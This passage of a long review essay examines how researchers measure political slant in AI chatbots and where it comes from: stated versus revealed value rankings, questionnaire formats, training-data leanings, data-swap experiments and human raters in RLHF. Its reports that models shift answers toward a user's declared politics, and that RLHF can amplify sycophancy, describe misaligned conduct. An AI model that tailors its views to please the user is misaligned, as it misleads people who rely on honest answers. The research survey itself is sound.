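With *n* values, the rank correlation is 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a value's two ranks. Here two values each differ by one rank, so the sum is 2 and the correlation is 0.5. If the model may answer "depends", the eight weak comparisons are excluded. Privacy then wins all 12 of its remaining comparisons and truthfulness wins 10 of 12, so the order matches the one from the dilemmas and the correlation is 1.

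Suppose the model can also abstain in the dilemmas, and it decides only three easy ones. It lets a novelist give a villain a neighbour's first name (creativity over privacy), helps with an invented history of a fantasy kingdom (creativity over truthfulness) and reports a dangerous infection (truthfulness over privacy). These three choices reverse its revealed ranking, even though it would choose as before in the dilemmas it skipped if it had to decide them.

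| Format | Stated order | Revealed order | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice in both | Truthfulness, privacy, creativity | Privacy, truthfulness, creativity | 0.5 |
| Neutral stated answers allowed | Privacy, truthfulness, creativity | Privacy, truthfulness, creativity | 1 |
| Neutral answers allowed in both | Privacy, truthfulness, creativity | Creativity, truthfulness, privacy | −1 |

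The low correlations in the third format are therefore poor evidence that models contradict themselves. But the 0.7 correlation for Llama-3.1-405B isn't its true level of consistency, because it covers only the comparisons on which the model had a firm answer. The researchers also rewrote the stated questions to make them more uniform, and some of the rise could come from the new wording.

Dropping the neutral answers is a serious limitation for studying political neutrality. The chatbot in the rent-control example always stays neutral when a user asks for its view, so it would have no stated ranking. *Mind the Gap* leaves models out of the correlations if more than 99% of their answers are neutral. Its method can test whether the firm priorities a model states when questioned carry over to its choices, but not whether a model that takes no position in conversation takes one in its work,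 because that would require counting the neutral answers.

The researchers also tried to close the gap by giving each model its own stated ranking before the dilemmas and telling it to favor the higher-ranked value in every conflict. This rarely helped, and the Claude models' choices moved further from their rankings. So noisy questions probably don't explain the whole gap, though a list of 16 ranked values is hard to apply when several of them support each action.

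### Who the model takes the asker to be

In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) put the same questions to six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and changed only the person asking. They collected 30,990 responses. The questions came from the Political Compass and surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. For most of the Pew questions, the researchers could compare a model's answers with those of real Democrats and Republicans.

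The researchers ran the identity experiment on the 500 Pew questions that divided the two parties most. With no introduction, the models were closer to Democrats on 70% to 77% of them. When the request began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", the range dropped to 14% to 43%. When "progressive Democrat" replaced "conservative Republican", the range was 85% to 93%. On the researchers' main measure, which compares a model's answers with the distribution of answers in each party, the shift to the right was about eight times as large as the shift to the left.

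Some of this asymmetry arises because a model that already sides with Democrats on 75% of questions can't move much further left. Törnberg and Schimmel add that the models may already have assumed a left-leaning asker. When they asked the models to describe the likely asker of an ordinary test question, 94% of 353 replies named a researcher, pollster or academic, often citing the multiple-choice format. When they asked which answer this person wanted to hear, the models picked the one Democrats favour 75% of the time, compared with 87% for the declared progressive and 19% for the declared conservative.

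The experiment shows convincingly that models adapt to a declared identity, but it is less clear that the left lean comes from adapting to an imagined researcher. In a smaller test on 30 questions, the asker was an "ordinary American", a retiree with a postal survey or a student doing civics homework. The ordinary American and the retiree moved the answers to the right by about 0.03 on the researchers' scale, and the student made almost no difference, whereas the conservative Republican moved them by 0.47. If the lean were mainly politeness toward academics, the retiree should have shrunk it much more.

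Törnberg and Schimmel also found that models that leaned further left moved further right for the conservative (correlation 0.80). They interpret this as adaptation, because a model with a fixed ideology should shift little. But a model that starts further left must shift more to reach the same position, and the correlation is based on only six models.

These results also complicate matched pairs. A user who asks for a leaflet against rent control reveals something about their politics, while a user who asks for the model's opinion may not. If the model adapts to the user's apparent politics, the two leaflets in a pair differ in who seems to be asking as well as in the side they argue. A model could then look left-wing on a questionnaire with no information about the user and even-handed in its leaflets, even though its underlying tendencies are the same.

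### Where a model puts the centre

A questionnaire can also score a model as left-wing when the model is neutral by its own standard. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave the Political Compass test to eight open models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families, in 14 languages and with hundreds of combinations of wording and answer order. The larger models leaned left-wing and socially liberal. When the researchers told the models to answer as a centrist, the results stayed close to those without an assigned role. The researchers infer that the models "perceive" their usual stance as centrist.

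This is indirect evidence of how the models place themselves, because nobody asked them where they stood. When Gemma 3 27B answered as a centrist, it mostly gave milder versions of its usual answers. With no role, 71% of its answers on economic questions pointed left, and as a centrist 64% still did. The share of "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" answers fell much more, from 61% to 21%.

This suggests that training that rewards moderate wording could make a chatbot's answers sound neutral without changing which side they favour. But part of the gap may also come from the questionnaire, which dates from 2001. Debevc and colleagues warn that its zero point may not match the political centre of any real public.

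Scores near the centre are also hard to interpret. The smallest Gemma model scored there because its answers pointed left and right equally often, just as random answers would. Answer order can also distort the score. If the tester didn't vary the order, a model that always picked the first option would look strongly authoritarian, scoring 4.36 on a scale that runs to 10.

Letting the models explain themselves before choosing did not make them more neutral. In a small comparison in English, their scores on the economic axis moved left by 0.65 points, which is within the margin of error. When the Qwen models also reasoned at length first, they scored 1.91 points to the left of their direct answers. These were mostly small open models, and they still had to make a choice, so a commercial chatbot that can decline to answer might behave differently.

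### Thirty words from the Washington Post

The best-known recent test falls between an opinion question and a writing task. For *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026), the Washington Post put political questions to six models, and a reporter sorted the answers by hand according to whether they contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* lists the share with left-leaning arguments only: 80% for GPT-5.5, 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The share was 50% for Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab markets as conservative.

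The Post told the models to write at most 30 words, at the level of a 14-year-old. It is hard to give a fair account of both sides of the death penalty in two short sentences. The instructions also ruled out the first person and called the answer an "essay", and writing a short essay on a question is a different task from telling a user one's own opinion. OpenAI and Google told the Post that they couldn't reproduce the one-sided answers. Anthropic objected that Claude usually has more space for context.

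A critic who repeated the test with the Post's instructions got similar results, but the share of left-only answers was much lower without those instructions. GPT-5.5's share fell from about 80% to 62% without the word limit, and to 34% without any of the instructions. Claude Opus 4.8's fell from 38% to 17% and then to 9%. The critic also objected to some questions, such as whether the United States should conquer new territory, because few Republicans would give the supposedly right-wing answer. After the critic removed those questions, 16% of GPT-5.5's answers and none of Claude's were left-only.

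Those figures show that much of the Post's headline number comes from its format. They don't show that the longer answers were neutral, because an answer can mention both sides and still favour one. More space mostly turned one-sided answers into two-sided answers that still leaned one way. When two newer models regraded the last set of answers for preference, 73% of GPT-5.5's favoured the left at least slightly, compared with 30% of Claude's.

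The Decoder raises a different objection, that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus. This objection matters less for questions such as the death penalty, where people can agree on the facts and still disagree about what to do.

The Post modelled its test on a study by Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Andrew Hall and Justin Grimmer of Stanford. It took its questions from the study and used the same instructions, but the study allowed longer answers. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that the researchers put 30 questions to 24 models and had more than 10,000 Americans judge the answers. On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all of the models' answers as left-leaning, and both Democrats and Republicans noticed the slant. Hall told Harrison that the team avoided political quizzes because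 they don't resemble ordinary use. OpenAI makes the same complaint about multiple-choice tests.

The two studies agree on the general direction but not on every company. The American public saw DeepSeek's models as neutral in 2025, but DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked second for one-sided answers in the Post's test. DeepSeek had released newer models in between, but the studies also differed in length limit and judging method, so comparing them can't show whether DeepSeek's models moved left.

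### What a fair test would hold constant

No study has yet estimated how much of the gap comes from measurement. Format clearly has a large effect on how strong a model's stated leaning looks, and can even affect whether the model seems to have one. It has less effect on the direction, since most of these methods show a lean to the left. The main exceptions are the results from Barmettler's referendums and the answers models give to someone who says they are conservative.

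A fair test of the gap would change only the task. For rent control, a tester could ask one version of one model for its view in 200 words, and then for 200-word leaflets for and against. The requests would have to use the same language and any standing instructions would have to match. The requests would also have to appear to come from the same person, so the tester could say in each one that the user runs a print shop with customers on both sides.

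A grader also needs to judge the opinion by the same criteria as the matched leaflets, instead of measuring it from a questionnaire's zero point. The model should be as free to decline to write the leaflets as it is to decline to answer the question. The tester would count refusals and neutral answers as results and repeat every request in several wordings to tell a stable lean from chance variation.

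The tester could usefully add a forced choice on the same topic and report it separately. Suppose the chatbot gives a balanced opinion, picks rent control when it has to choose, and writes a better leaflet for rent control than against it. The forced choice and the leaflets would then agree, and the neutral opinion would look like a learned response to one kind of question. If the leaflets were equally good, the forced choice would show a lean that doesn't affect the chatbot's writing, and the only gap would be between its answers to the open question and the forced choice.

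## Does the slant come from the training text?

If a chatbot writes a better leaflet for rent control than against it, the cause may be an imbalance in its training text. Outsiders can check this only for a few open models. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) measured the political content of such models' training data and compared it with the positions the models take. They first released the study in September 2025 and have since revised it to cover Olmo 3.

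### Left-leaning and right-leaning documents

Ceron and colleagues chose three models whose training data barely overlap: Olmo 3, Falcon2 from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Pythia, an older research model from the non-profit EleutherAI. A skew shared by models trained on the same web pages would be little evidence about web text in general.

The researchers sampled documents at random, giving each document in a dataset the same chance of selection. They took 500,000 documents from Olmo 3's main pretraining data, 200,000 from most of the other datasets, and all of the roughly 255,000 in its preference data. They left out code and mathematics collections and discarded non-English documents, so the results describe ordinary English prose.

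Two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, then labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Their instructions described American politics, listing "death tax" and "pro-life" as signs of a right-leaning text and "corporate welfare" and "pro-choice" as signs of a left-leaning one. The models also had to consider which policies a text supported and what it left out. If only one model labelled a document neutral, the document kept the other model's label. If one chose left and the other chose right, the document kept Gemma's label. "Neutral" covers everything else, from recipes to balanced reports on elections.

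| Training text | Model and stage | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, later pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Fine-tuning data | Olmo 3, SFT | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
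| Preference data | Olmo 3, DPO | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every dataset. The ratio is highest in the fine-tuning data, because the share of right-leaning text is about five-sixths lower there than in the main pretraining data, while the share of left-leaning text is only about two-fifths lower. The preference data is harder to interpret, because the count doesn't show whether the left-leaning text was in the preferred or the rejected answers.

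Sampling error is small, but the classifier makes mistakes. On 2,923 American news articles that people had labelled, it correctly identified 75% of the right-leaning articles and 59% of the left-leaning ones. It often labelled the ones it missed as neutral, so the true ratios could be higher than the table shows.

The classifier also assigned a side to 14% of the neutral articles. Its error rate must be much lower on training text, because it assigned a side to only about 6% of documents in Dolma 3. But neutral documents are so numerous that even rare errors matter. If the classifier wrongly assigned a side to 1% of the neutral documents in the fine-tuning data, those errors would make up more than a third of the documents it labelled left or right. Ceron and colleagues tested the classifier on news articles and web documents but not on chatbot conversations, so the figure of 6.28 is less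 certain than the pretraining figures.

As a second check, the researchers looked at which news sites the documents came from. In the three datasets that record web addresses, left-leaning outlets supplied 80% to 86% of the documents from outlets with a known leaning. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because 74 of the 94 popular American outlets on their list count as left-leaning, so a sample drawn equally from every outlet would already be 79% left-leaning.

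### Do the models take the same positions as the text?

The overall ratio doesn't show which positions the text supports, so Ceron and colleagues also measured support for eight policies:

- expanded environmental protection
- an expanded welfare state
- a liberal society, meaning civil rights, minority protections and gender equality
- an open foreign policy
- a liberal economic policy, meaning free markets and deregulation
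- a restrictive financial policy, meaning budget cuts and lower debt
- restrictive migration policy
- law and order

GPT-5.4 mini labelled each document as supporting, opposing or neutral on each policy. A dataset's score is the number of supporting documents minus opposing ones, divided by the total of the two. In the pretraining data of the earlier OLMo 2, for example, 1,427 documents supported a larger welfare state and 438 opposed it, for a score of 0.53.

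The researchers scored the models on 239 statements from online voting guides in seven European countries. One is that childcare should be free for all parents for at least three days a week, and agreeing with it counts as support for the welfare state. Each statement had six versions, including a negated one and one with the opposite meaning. They paired each version with 12 sets of instructions and collected 30 answers to each pairing, or 2,160 answers per statement. The score is 1 or −1 if a model always takes the same side, and close to 0 if it keeps switching sides.

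The training text and the models mostly leaned the same way. Both favoured environmental protection, welfare, an open foreign policy and a liberal society, and opposed free-market policies, budget cuts and limits on migration, except that Pythia slightly favoured restricting migration. Political leanings were significantly stronger in the fine-tuning data than in the pretraining data on five of the eight issues, and stronger in the preference data on three.

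The correlation between text and model was 0.91 to 0.96 for the versions of Olmo 3 and 0.88 for Falcon2. For Pythia it was 0.66, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.93, so it was not statistically significant. Pythia often failed to give a valid answer. The average over seven comparisons was 0.88, but five of those come from Olmo 3 and are not independent.

#### What a correlation of 0.88 can show

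Each correlation uses eight data points, one per issue. The left-wing position is support on four of the issues and opposition on the other four, which makes a high correlation easy to get.

Suppose a dataset and a model both lean left on all eight issues, but how strongly the text leans on an issue is unrelated to how strongly the model does. If both strengths are spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.8, the average strength is 0.5, so the covariance of the two sets of scores is 0.5² = 0.25. The variance of each set is 0.5² + 0.6²/12 = 0.28. The expected correlation is therefore about 0.25/0.28, or 0.89, almost the same as the reported average.

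The result is good evidence that the text and the models lean the same way, but weak evidence that a stronger skew in the text produces a stronger leaning in the model. One issue, law and order, does point to the second claim, because it has the weakest position in most of the datasets and most of the models are closest to zero on it.

The correlations also cannot show that a model's positions came from its own training data. The four pretraining datasets resemble one another closely, with an average correlation of 0.96, so Falcon2's positions would probably match Olmo 3's training text about as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues say they found an association, not a cause.

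Only Olmo 3 could be followed through every stage of training. Its base model already leans in the same direction as the finished one, as we would expect if the slant came from skewed training text. But the base model had seen instruction data late in pretraining, so its lean may not come from web text alone. Falcon2's base model leans the same way on most issues, which gives the explanation some further support.

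The biggest limitation for explaining slanted leaflets is that the models only stated their leanings by responding to statements, and no one asked them to write anything for either side. A skewed corpus also doesn't necessarily lead to a weak leaflet. Even if only about 2% of ordinary English documents lean right, a corpus of several trillion tokens contains billions of tokens of right-leaning prose, so a model trained on it has plenty of examples to draw on when a landlord asks for a leaflet. The left-leaning examples may be better as well as more numerous, but a count of documents doesn't measure quality.

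### Experiments that change the text

Researchers can test whether training text causes the slant by training copies of one model on different text. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) did this in an early study, *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. They continued pretraining two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six collections of text: left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning material from news sites, and the same three categories from the discussion site Reddit. Then they gave the models the Political Compass test, which scores social and economic views from −10 to 10.

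The models generally shifted toward the political leaning of the text they were trained on. The largest shift came from left-leaning Reddit posts, which moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 (conservative) to −3.03 (liberal). Most of the other shifts were small. News articles changed RoBERTa's social score by 0.64 points on average, compared with 1.60 for social media.

Feng and colleagues also turned the partisan versions of RoBERTa into detectors of hate speech and misinformation, using the same training examples for each version. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the detectors differed in how well they detected hate speech against particular groups and misinformation from particular media sources. This is useful evidence because the detectors classify text without giving opinions. However, RoBERTa predates chatbots and can't write a leaflet, so the experiment didn't test slanted writing.

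Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, ran a more relevant experiment because it included post-training. They gave Llama 2 13B, which had little Chinese in its original training data, extra pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents: news articles scripted by the Chinese government, unscripted articles from state-controlled media on the same topics and dates, or a random sample of Chinese web text. Each version then went through ordinary post-training in English.

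After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model answered questions in Chinese about China's government more favourably than the original did almost 80% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if training had no effect. The other two sets also made the answers more favourable, but by less. When the researchers asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country, while the version trained on the same number of random web documents still answered that it is an autocratic state.

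So a slant from pretraining text can survive post-training, though the conditions here made that more likely. Post-training was in English and the effect was strongest in Chinese, so post-training may have barely changed what the model had learned from Chinese text. A few thousand articles can also have a large effect on a model that has seen little Chinese. The English-language web already contains so many American arguments about rent or taxes that a similar amount of new text might have much less effect.

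Comparing finished models from different countries is a poor substitute for such experiments. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (2026) points out that a developer's region affects both the choice of training text and the rules for moderating answers, and that outsiders can't easily separate the two. Waight and colleagues partly avoided this problem by asking the same commercial models about 37 countries in English and in each country's main language. The local-language answers tended to be more favourable to governments that control the press more tightly. This correlation fits their account but doesn't prove it.

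#### Wikipedia against Grokipedia

*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) reports the intervention closest to ordinary chatbot use. The researchers trained one copy of a Qwen3 model on 52,304 Wikipedia articles and another on the Grokipedia versions of the same articles. Grokipedia is the AI-written encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI, and other research had found its political content to be further to the right than Wikipedia's.

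The models then held five-turn debates with simulated users who had left-wing or right-wing values. In some debates, both kinds of user defended the same position for different reasons. A left-wing user might oppose a tax rise because of the burden on workers, and a right-wing user because of state overreach. Other language models judged whether the debating model accepted each user's argument.

After training on Wikipedia, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model accepted left-wing users' arguments 13.1 percentage points more often than right-wing users'. After training on Grokipedia, it accepted them 1.2 points less often. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the gap was 8.6 points after training on Wikipedia and 0.1 after training on Grokipedia. These figures are adjusted for other differences between the debates.

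This is a revealed leaning in a loose sense. It shows that political text can change how a model treats the two sides, not only how it answers a questionnaire. It doesn't show where Qwen3's original preference for left-wing users came from, since right-leaning text added later could cancel a leaning of any origin.

The articles removed most or all of the gap, even though they amount to a tiny fraction of a modern pretraining corpus. Text that a model sees late in training may therefore affect it much more than the amount of text suggests. If so, Olmo 3's heavily skewed fine-tuning data could matter as much as its pretraining data, which is far larger but less skewed.

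### Partisanship, subject matter or expert agreement

Some of the skew behind the left-to-right ratio of 1.77 may come from what counts as left-leaning, so the ratio doesn't mean that activists wrote the extra left-leaning text. Ceron and colleagues used issue definitions that treat support for civil rights and minority protections as support for a liberal society, and therefore as left-wing. A page that condemns racial discrimination could count as left-leaning, though many conservatives would agree with it.

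This probably affects the post-training data most. In OLMo 2's fine-tuning data, 1,466 documents supported a liberal society and 43 opposed it. Together, these made up 58% of the positions that documents took on the eight issues, compared with 28% in the model's pretraining data. The keywords for two common topics in Olmo 3's fine-tuning data include "stereotypes", "harmful" and "respect". Much of this material may be an assistant declining to insult a group of people rather than campaigning for a party, but it could still teach a model to respond to some political requests more warmly than others.

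Subject matter has a similar effect. Left-leaning documents in the samples dealt more with minority rights, renewable energy and affordable housing, while right-leaning ones dealt more with markets, taxation, Christianity and gun laws. The overall ratio therefore reflects both the side people take and the subjects they write about. The relevant figure for the leaflets would be the number of texts for and against rent control, which the study doesn't report.

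In OLMo 2's pretraining data, documents in favour of environmental protection outnumbered those against by 4 to 1. Expert agreement on climate change could account for part of this skew. The classifier's instructions were to mark a text as neutral if it took no clear position, so a climate scientist's call to cut emissions would count as taking a side, but a plain report on rising temperatures shouldn't. On migration, where values matter more, documents opposing restrictions outnumbered those supporting them by only 1.4 to 1.

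But scientific agreement can't explain the skew on every issue, because it can't settle questions such as how much a government should spend. In the same data, opponents outnumbered supporters by about 3.6 to 1 on budget cuts and about 3.1 to 1 on free-market policies. The skew more plausibly has several sources, and their mix differs from issue to issue.

A model learns a skew in its training text the same way whatever caused it. But the cause matters for judging whether the model's slant is a fault, since one side's leaflet may be more persuasive partly because that side has better evidence. Ceron and colleagues don't argue for equal amounts of left-wing and right-wing text, and they use the word "stances" because "bias" implies something to correct.

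### Base models, tuned models and neutral answers

Earlier comparisons of base and post-trained models don't all support the skewed-text explanation. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, summarise a 2023 study by Santurkar and colleagues that used 1,498 American opinion questions. The base models in that study leaned conservative, and models trained on human feedback had shifted left. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise cites studies including Potter and colleagues (2024) and Rozado (2024) as evidence that tuned models lean further left than their base models.

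If those older base models really were conservative, left-leaning web text can't explain why the finished models leaned left. But in Olmo 3, the base model already leans left, and post-training mostly strengthens the leaning. The models, dates and questions all differ, and base models answer questionnaires badly, so the older findings are weak evidence either way. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) also found a considerable left-wing leaning in tuned models but concluded that the Political Compass exaggerates it for some of them.

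Post-training also makes models answer "neutral" more often. *Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) gave models posts by politicians from 23 countries and let them choose between support, oppose, neutral and not sure. The share of neutral answers was higher in the tuned version than in the base model for all three families: it rose from 3.1% to 22.1% for Gemma, from 0% to 11.4% for Llama, and from 5.1% to 16.2% for Qwen. Base models follow instructions poorly, which may account for some of the increase.

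A skewed corpus wouldn't produce this change. Suppose a model reproduced only the partisan documents in Olmo 3's main pretraining data, in their original proportions. If asked about rent control many times, it would argue the left-wing case in about 64% of its answers and the right-wing case in 36%, rather than write a balanced answer each time. A base model can write balanced answers because pretraining text also contains encyclopedia articles and other balanced writing, but the left-to-right ratio wouldn't make it do so whenever a user asks for its opinion.

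*The Neutral Mask* (2026) hints at how a model can have a political leaning yet give neutral answers. The researchers altered the internal activity of a base model and its tuned version to push both toward partisan content. An internal measure of partisanship moved by the same amount in both, but on political prompts the base model's text became partisan while the tuned model's stayed balanced. This suggests that post-training left the model's political associations in place but changed how it turns them into text, though the evidence comes from only one pair of models and 12 prompts.

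Skewed training text can therefore explain the direction of a chatbot's slant, but its neutral answers need another cause, most likely in post-training.

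## Does the slant come from the people who rate answers?

The people who compare a model's answers during post-training are another possible source of its politics. If raters lean left, training on their choices could strengthen a slant that began in the web text, or create a new one. For a rater's opinion to end up in a chatbot's leaflets, four things have to be true:

1. The raters lean one way on the issue as a group. If supporters of tenants and landlords were equally common among them, their preferences would largely cancel out.
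2. Their views affect which answer they mark as better, even though their instructions tell them to judge other qualities.
3. The reward model learns this political pattern along with everything else that raters like, such as clarity and accuracy.
4. Training for higher reward makes the favoured kind of answer more common, in leaflets as well as in opinions.

A related task provides some evidence for the second condition. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) cites research by Sap and colleagues, who found that people's beliefs and identities influence which texts they label as toxic. The paper also explains that more data may not help, because random errors shrink as the number of comparisons grows, but a leaning that most raters share stays in the average.

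Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when the last two conditions hold. They study a model's tendency to agree with a user's false beliefs, but much of their mathematics applies to any trait that raters favour. In a reward model, the chance that a rater prefers one answer to another is usually 1/(1 + exp(*b* − *a*)), where *a* and *b* are the rewards of the two answers. If raters choose a tenant-friendly answer over an equally good landlord-friendly one 55% of the time, the tenant-friendly answer's reward is higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2.

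In an idealised version of training, the new probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability times exp(*βr*), where *r* is the answer's reward and *β* is how strongly training favours high-reward answers. If the model gave the two answers equally often before training, the tenant-friendly share rises to 73% when *β* is 5 and to 88% when *β* is 10. A slight leaning among raters can therefore become a strong one in the model. But if the model already gave the tenant-friendly answer 99% of the time, training with *β* at 5 would only raise that to 99.6%.

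This example is about opinions, and raters would find it harder to slant leaflets. When a user asks for a leaflet against rent control, both answers a rater sees will probably argue against it. A rater who supports tenants could add to the slant only by choosing the weaker leaflet, or by objecting to rousing language they would accept from their own side. That is possible, but the rater would be going against the task more openly than when choosing between two opinions.

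### Who the raters are

The best-known raters are the contractors who helped train InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 of them and that 19 answered a voluntary survey. The finding that roughly half of the raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi is therefore based on about eight people. About three respondents were American, and nearly 90% had a university degree. The published results don't cover their politics.

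OpenAI screened raters for agreement with its researchers, and this may have mattered more than the raters' nationality. The test covered ranking answers and judging sensitive texts, including political ones, and the cutoff was roughly 75% agreement. The researchers also wrote the instructions and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room. They acknowledge that they were training the model on their own preferences as well as the raters'. Any political slant that entered at this stage could therefore have come from either group.

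The InstructGPT researchers told raters to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, so even raters who supported rent control should have given a good leaflet against it a high rating. The researchers also told raters to reward humility about what is known, and they suspect this is partly why InstructGPT hedged too much. Raters who followed this instruction might choose a balanced answer about rent control regardless of their own politics. The same raters could then have taught a model to give neutral opinions while their views affected the other text it wrote.

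Political requests were probably a small part of the data. Contractors marked 7.7% of the prompts used to train the reward model as asking for opinionated content and 1.1% as asking for a moral judgement. Opinionated content would include restaurant reviews as well as campaign leaflets. For most prompts, only one contractor compared the answers.

Other early groups of raters were quite different. The 21 people who answered OpenAI's survey for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) were more likely to be White and American. DeepMind's raters for *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) all lived in the United Kingdom, and 81% were White. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reports that Anthropic's raters for a 2022 study were all based in the United States and that 68% were White.

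Most models lean left, even though the companies that make them use raters from different countries. This is weak evidence that the main cause of slant is something the companies share, such as similar web text or instructions, rather than the raters' national politics. It is weak because nobody has published the raters' political views, and young graduates who do online work in English may have more in common with each other than with their compatriots.

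Chalkidis reviewed the public documents for six families of models, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, and found almost no information about the people who rated answers for the recent versions. Researchers have collected better data of their own in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), which records the age, religion, education, region and other traits of 1,500 people who rated chatbot answers. The dataset is useful for studying how different people rate answers, but it doesn't show who rated the answers of any commercial chatbot. Outsiders can't check even the first of the four conditions for the chatbots people use now.

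### Whose opinions the models share

Without information about the raters, researchers can compare the models' answers with the opinions of different groups of people. In the best-known example, a 2023 study by Santurkar and colleagues, models shifted left after post-training. According to Chalkidis's summary, the tuned models' answers were closest to the views of liberal, well-educated Americans with high incomes, while the base models' were closest to those of people with moderate views and low incomes. Other summaries place the base models further right, so the starting point is less certain than the direction of the change.

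A change during post-training could come from raters, but it could also come from the example answers and developers' instructions used at that stage. Chalkidis notes that the tuned models resemble groups that also look like the owners and skilled employees of technology companies. InstructGPT's raters were well educated too, but it would be surprising if contractors in Bangladesh and the Philippines had passed on the opinions of wealthy Americans.

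Reward models are a more direct place to look, because they turn raters' choices into scores. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) tested seven open reward models on 493 questions from Pew surveys. Each model scored every possible answer to a question. Yang converted the scores into percentages, as if the model were a population answering the survey, and measured how far they were from the percentages for 60 real groups of Americans.

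The reward models most resembled people in the American South with less formal education. People who earned less than $30,000 a year also ranked high, while people with more extreme political views ranked low. The seven models largely agreed on this order, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 across all groups and 0.83 when Yang ranked only political parties.

Santurkar and colleagues found almost the opposite for tuned chatbots. If reward models were passing on the opinions of liberal, well-educated raters, they should resemble liberal, well-educated people.

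However, Yang's measure may depend more on how evenly a group divides than on which side it takes. Suppose a reward model scores answers supporting rent control slightly higher, so that its scores convert to 55% for and 45% against. Its percentages are 5 points from those of a group that splits 50–50, and 35 points from those of a group that supports rent control by 90% to 10%. The model would therefore count as closer to the divided group, even though it would train a chatbot to favour rent control. In general, a reward model with weak preferences would tend to look more like groups whose answers are spread out than like people with extreme views.

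The results are also hard to trace to particular raters. The seven models learned from different data, and at least one, Starling, learned from AI feedback. The models' agreement could come from similar pretraining text or from the measure itself. Yang reports the same test statistic for group differences in the Pew data and in PRISM, so one of the two figures may be a copying error. None of the tests involved leaflets or other long texts.

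### Reward models trained on facts

The strongest evidence against blaming raters comes from reward models trained on facts instead of people's preferences. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) first tested three reward models trained on ordinary preference data. They used 13,855 pairs of political statements, with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic in each pair. All three models scored the left-leaning statements higher on average.

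Fulay and colleagues then trained new reward models that were supposed to recognise only truth. They started from three sizes of Pythia, one of the models whose pretraining data Ceron and colleagues found to lean left. They used four sets of true and false statements:

- TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that tempt models into false answers
- FEVER, which contains claims based on Wikipedia
- SciQ, which contains science questions
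- about 4,000 obvious facts and falsehoods that the researchers generated with language models

Each reward model learned to score a true answer or statement above a false one. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, the model still scored the left-leaning political statements higher. The larger models usually leaned further left.

#### What the researchers ruled out

Political examples in the data could have caused the lean, so Fulay and colleagues searched for political keywords and checked the matches by hand. About 2% of TruthfulQA had some political content, and less than 1% of each of the other datasets did. SciQ had 35 examples about climate change, and FEVER had 10 about politicians. The researchers also used GPT-3.5 to check 1,000 examples from each dataset and again found very little political content. Before training the models, they removed the political examples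 they had found, so those examples can't account for the lean.

Writing style was another possible cause of the lean. For example, if false statements and right-leaning statements both used the word "not" more often, a reward model could treat the two alike. Fulay and colleagues tested this with a simple model that uses only short sequences of words. It showed a similar lean when trained on the generated facts but no clear pattern when trained on the other three datasets, so style may explain one of the four results.

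The results by topic give little support to the idea that left-wing statements are truer. The left lean was strongest on labour unions, where science questions can't settle who is right. On taxes and the death penalty, the models trained on facts scored the right-leaning statements higher.

Pretraining is a more plausible source. If left-leaning views and reliable facts often appear in the same kinds of documents in Pythia's training text, training the model to reward facts could also make it reward those views. Fulay and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned about politically charged topics in pretraining, but they don't establish where the lean comes from. Another possible cause is the test statements, because GPT-3.5 wrote them and may have made the left-leaning ones sound more factual.

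#### What is left for raters to explain

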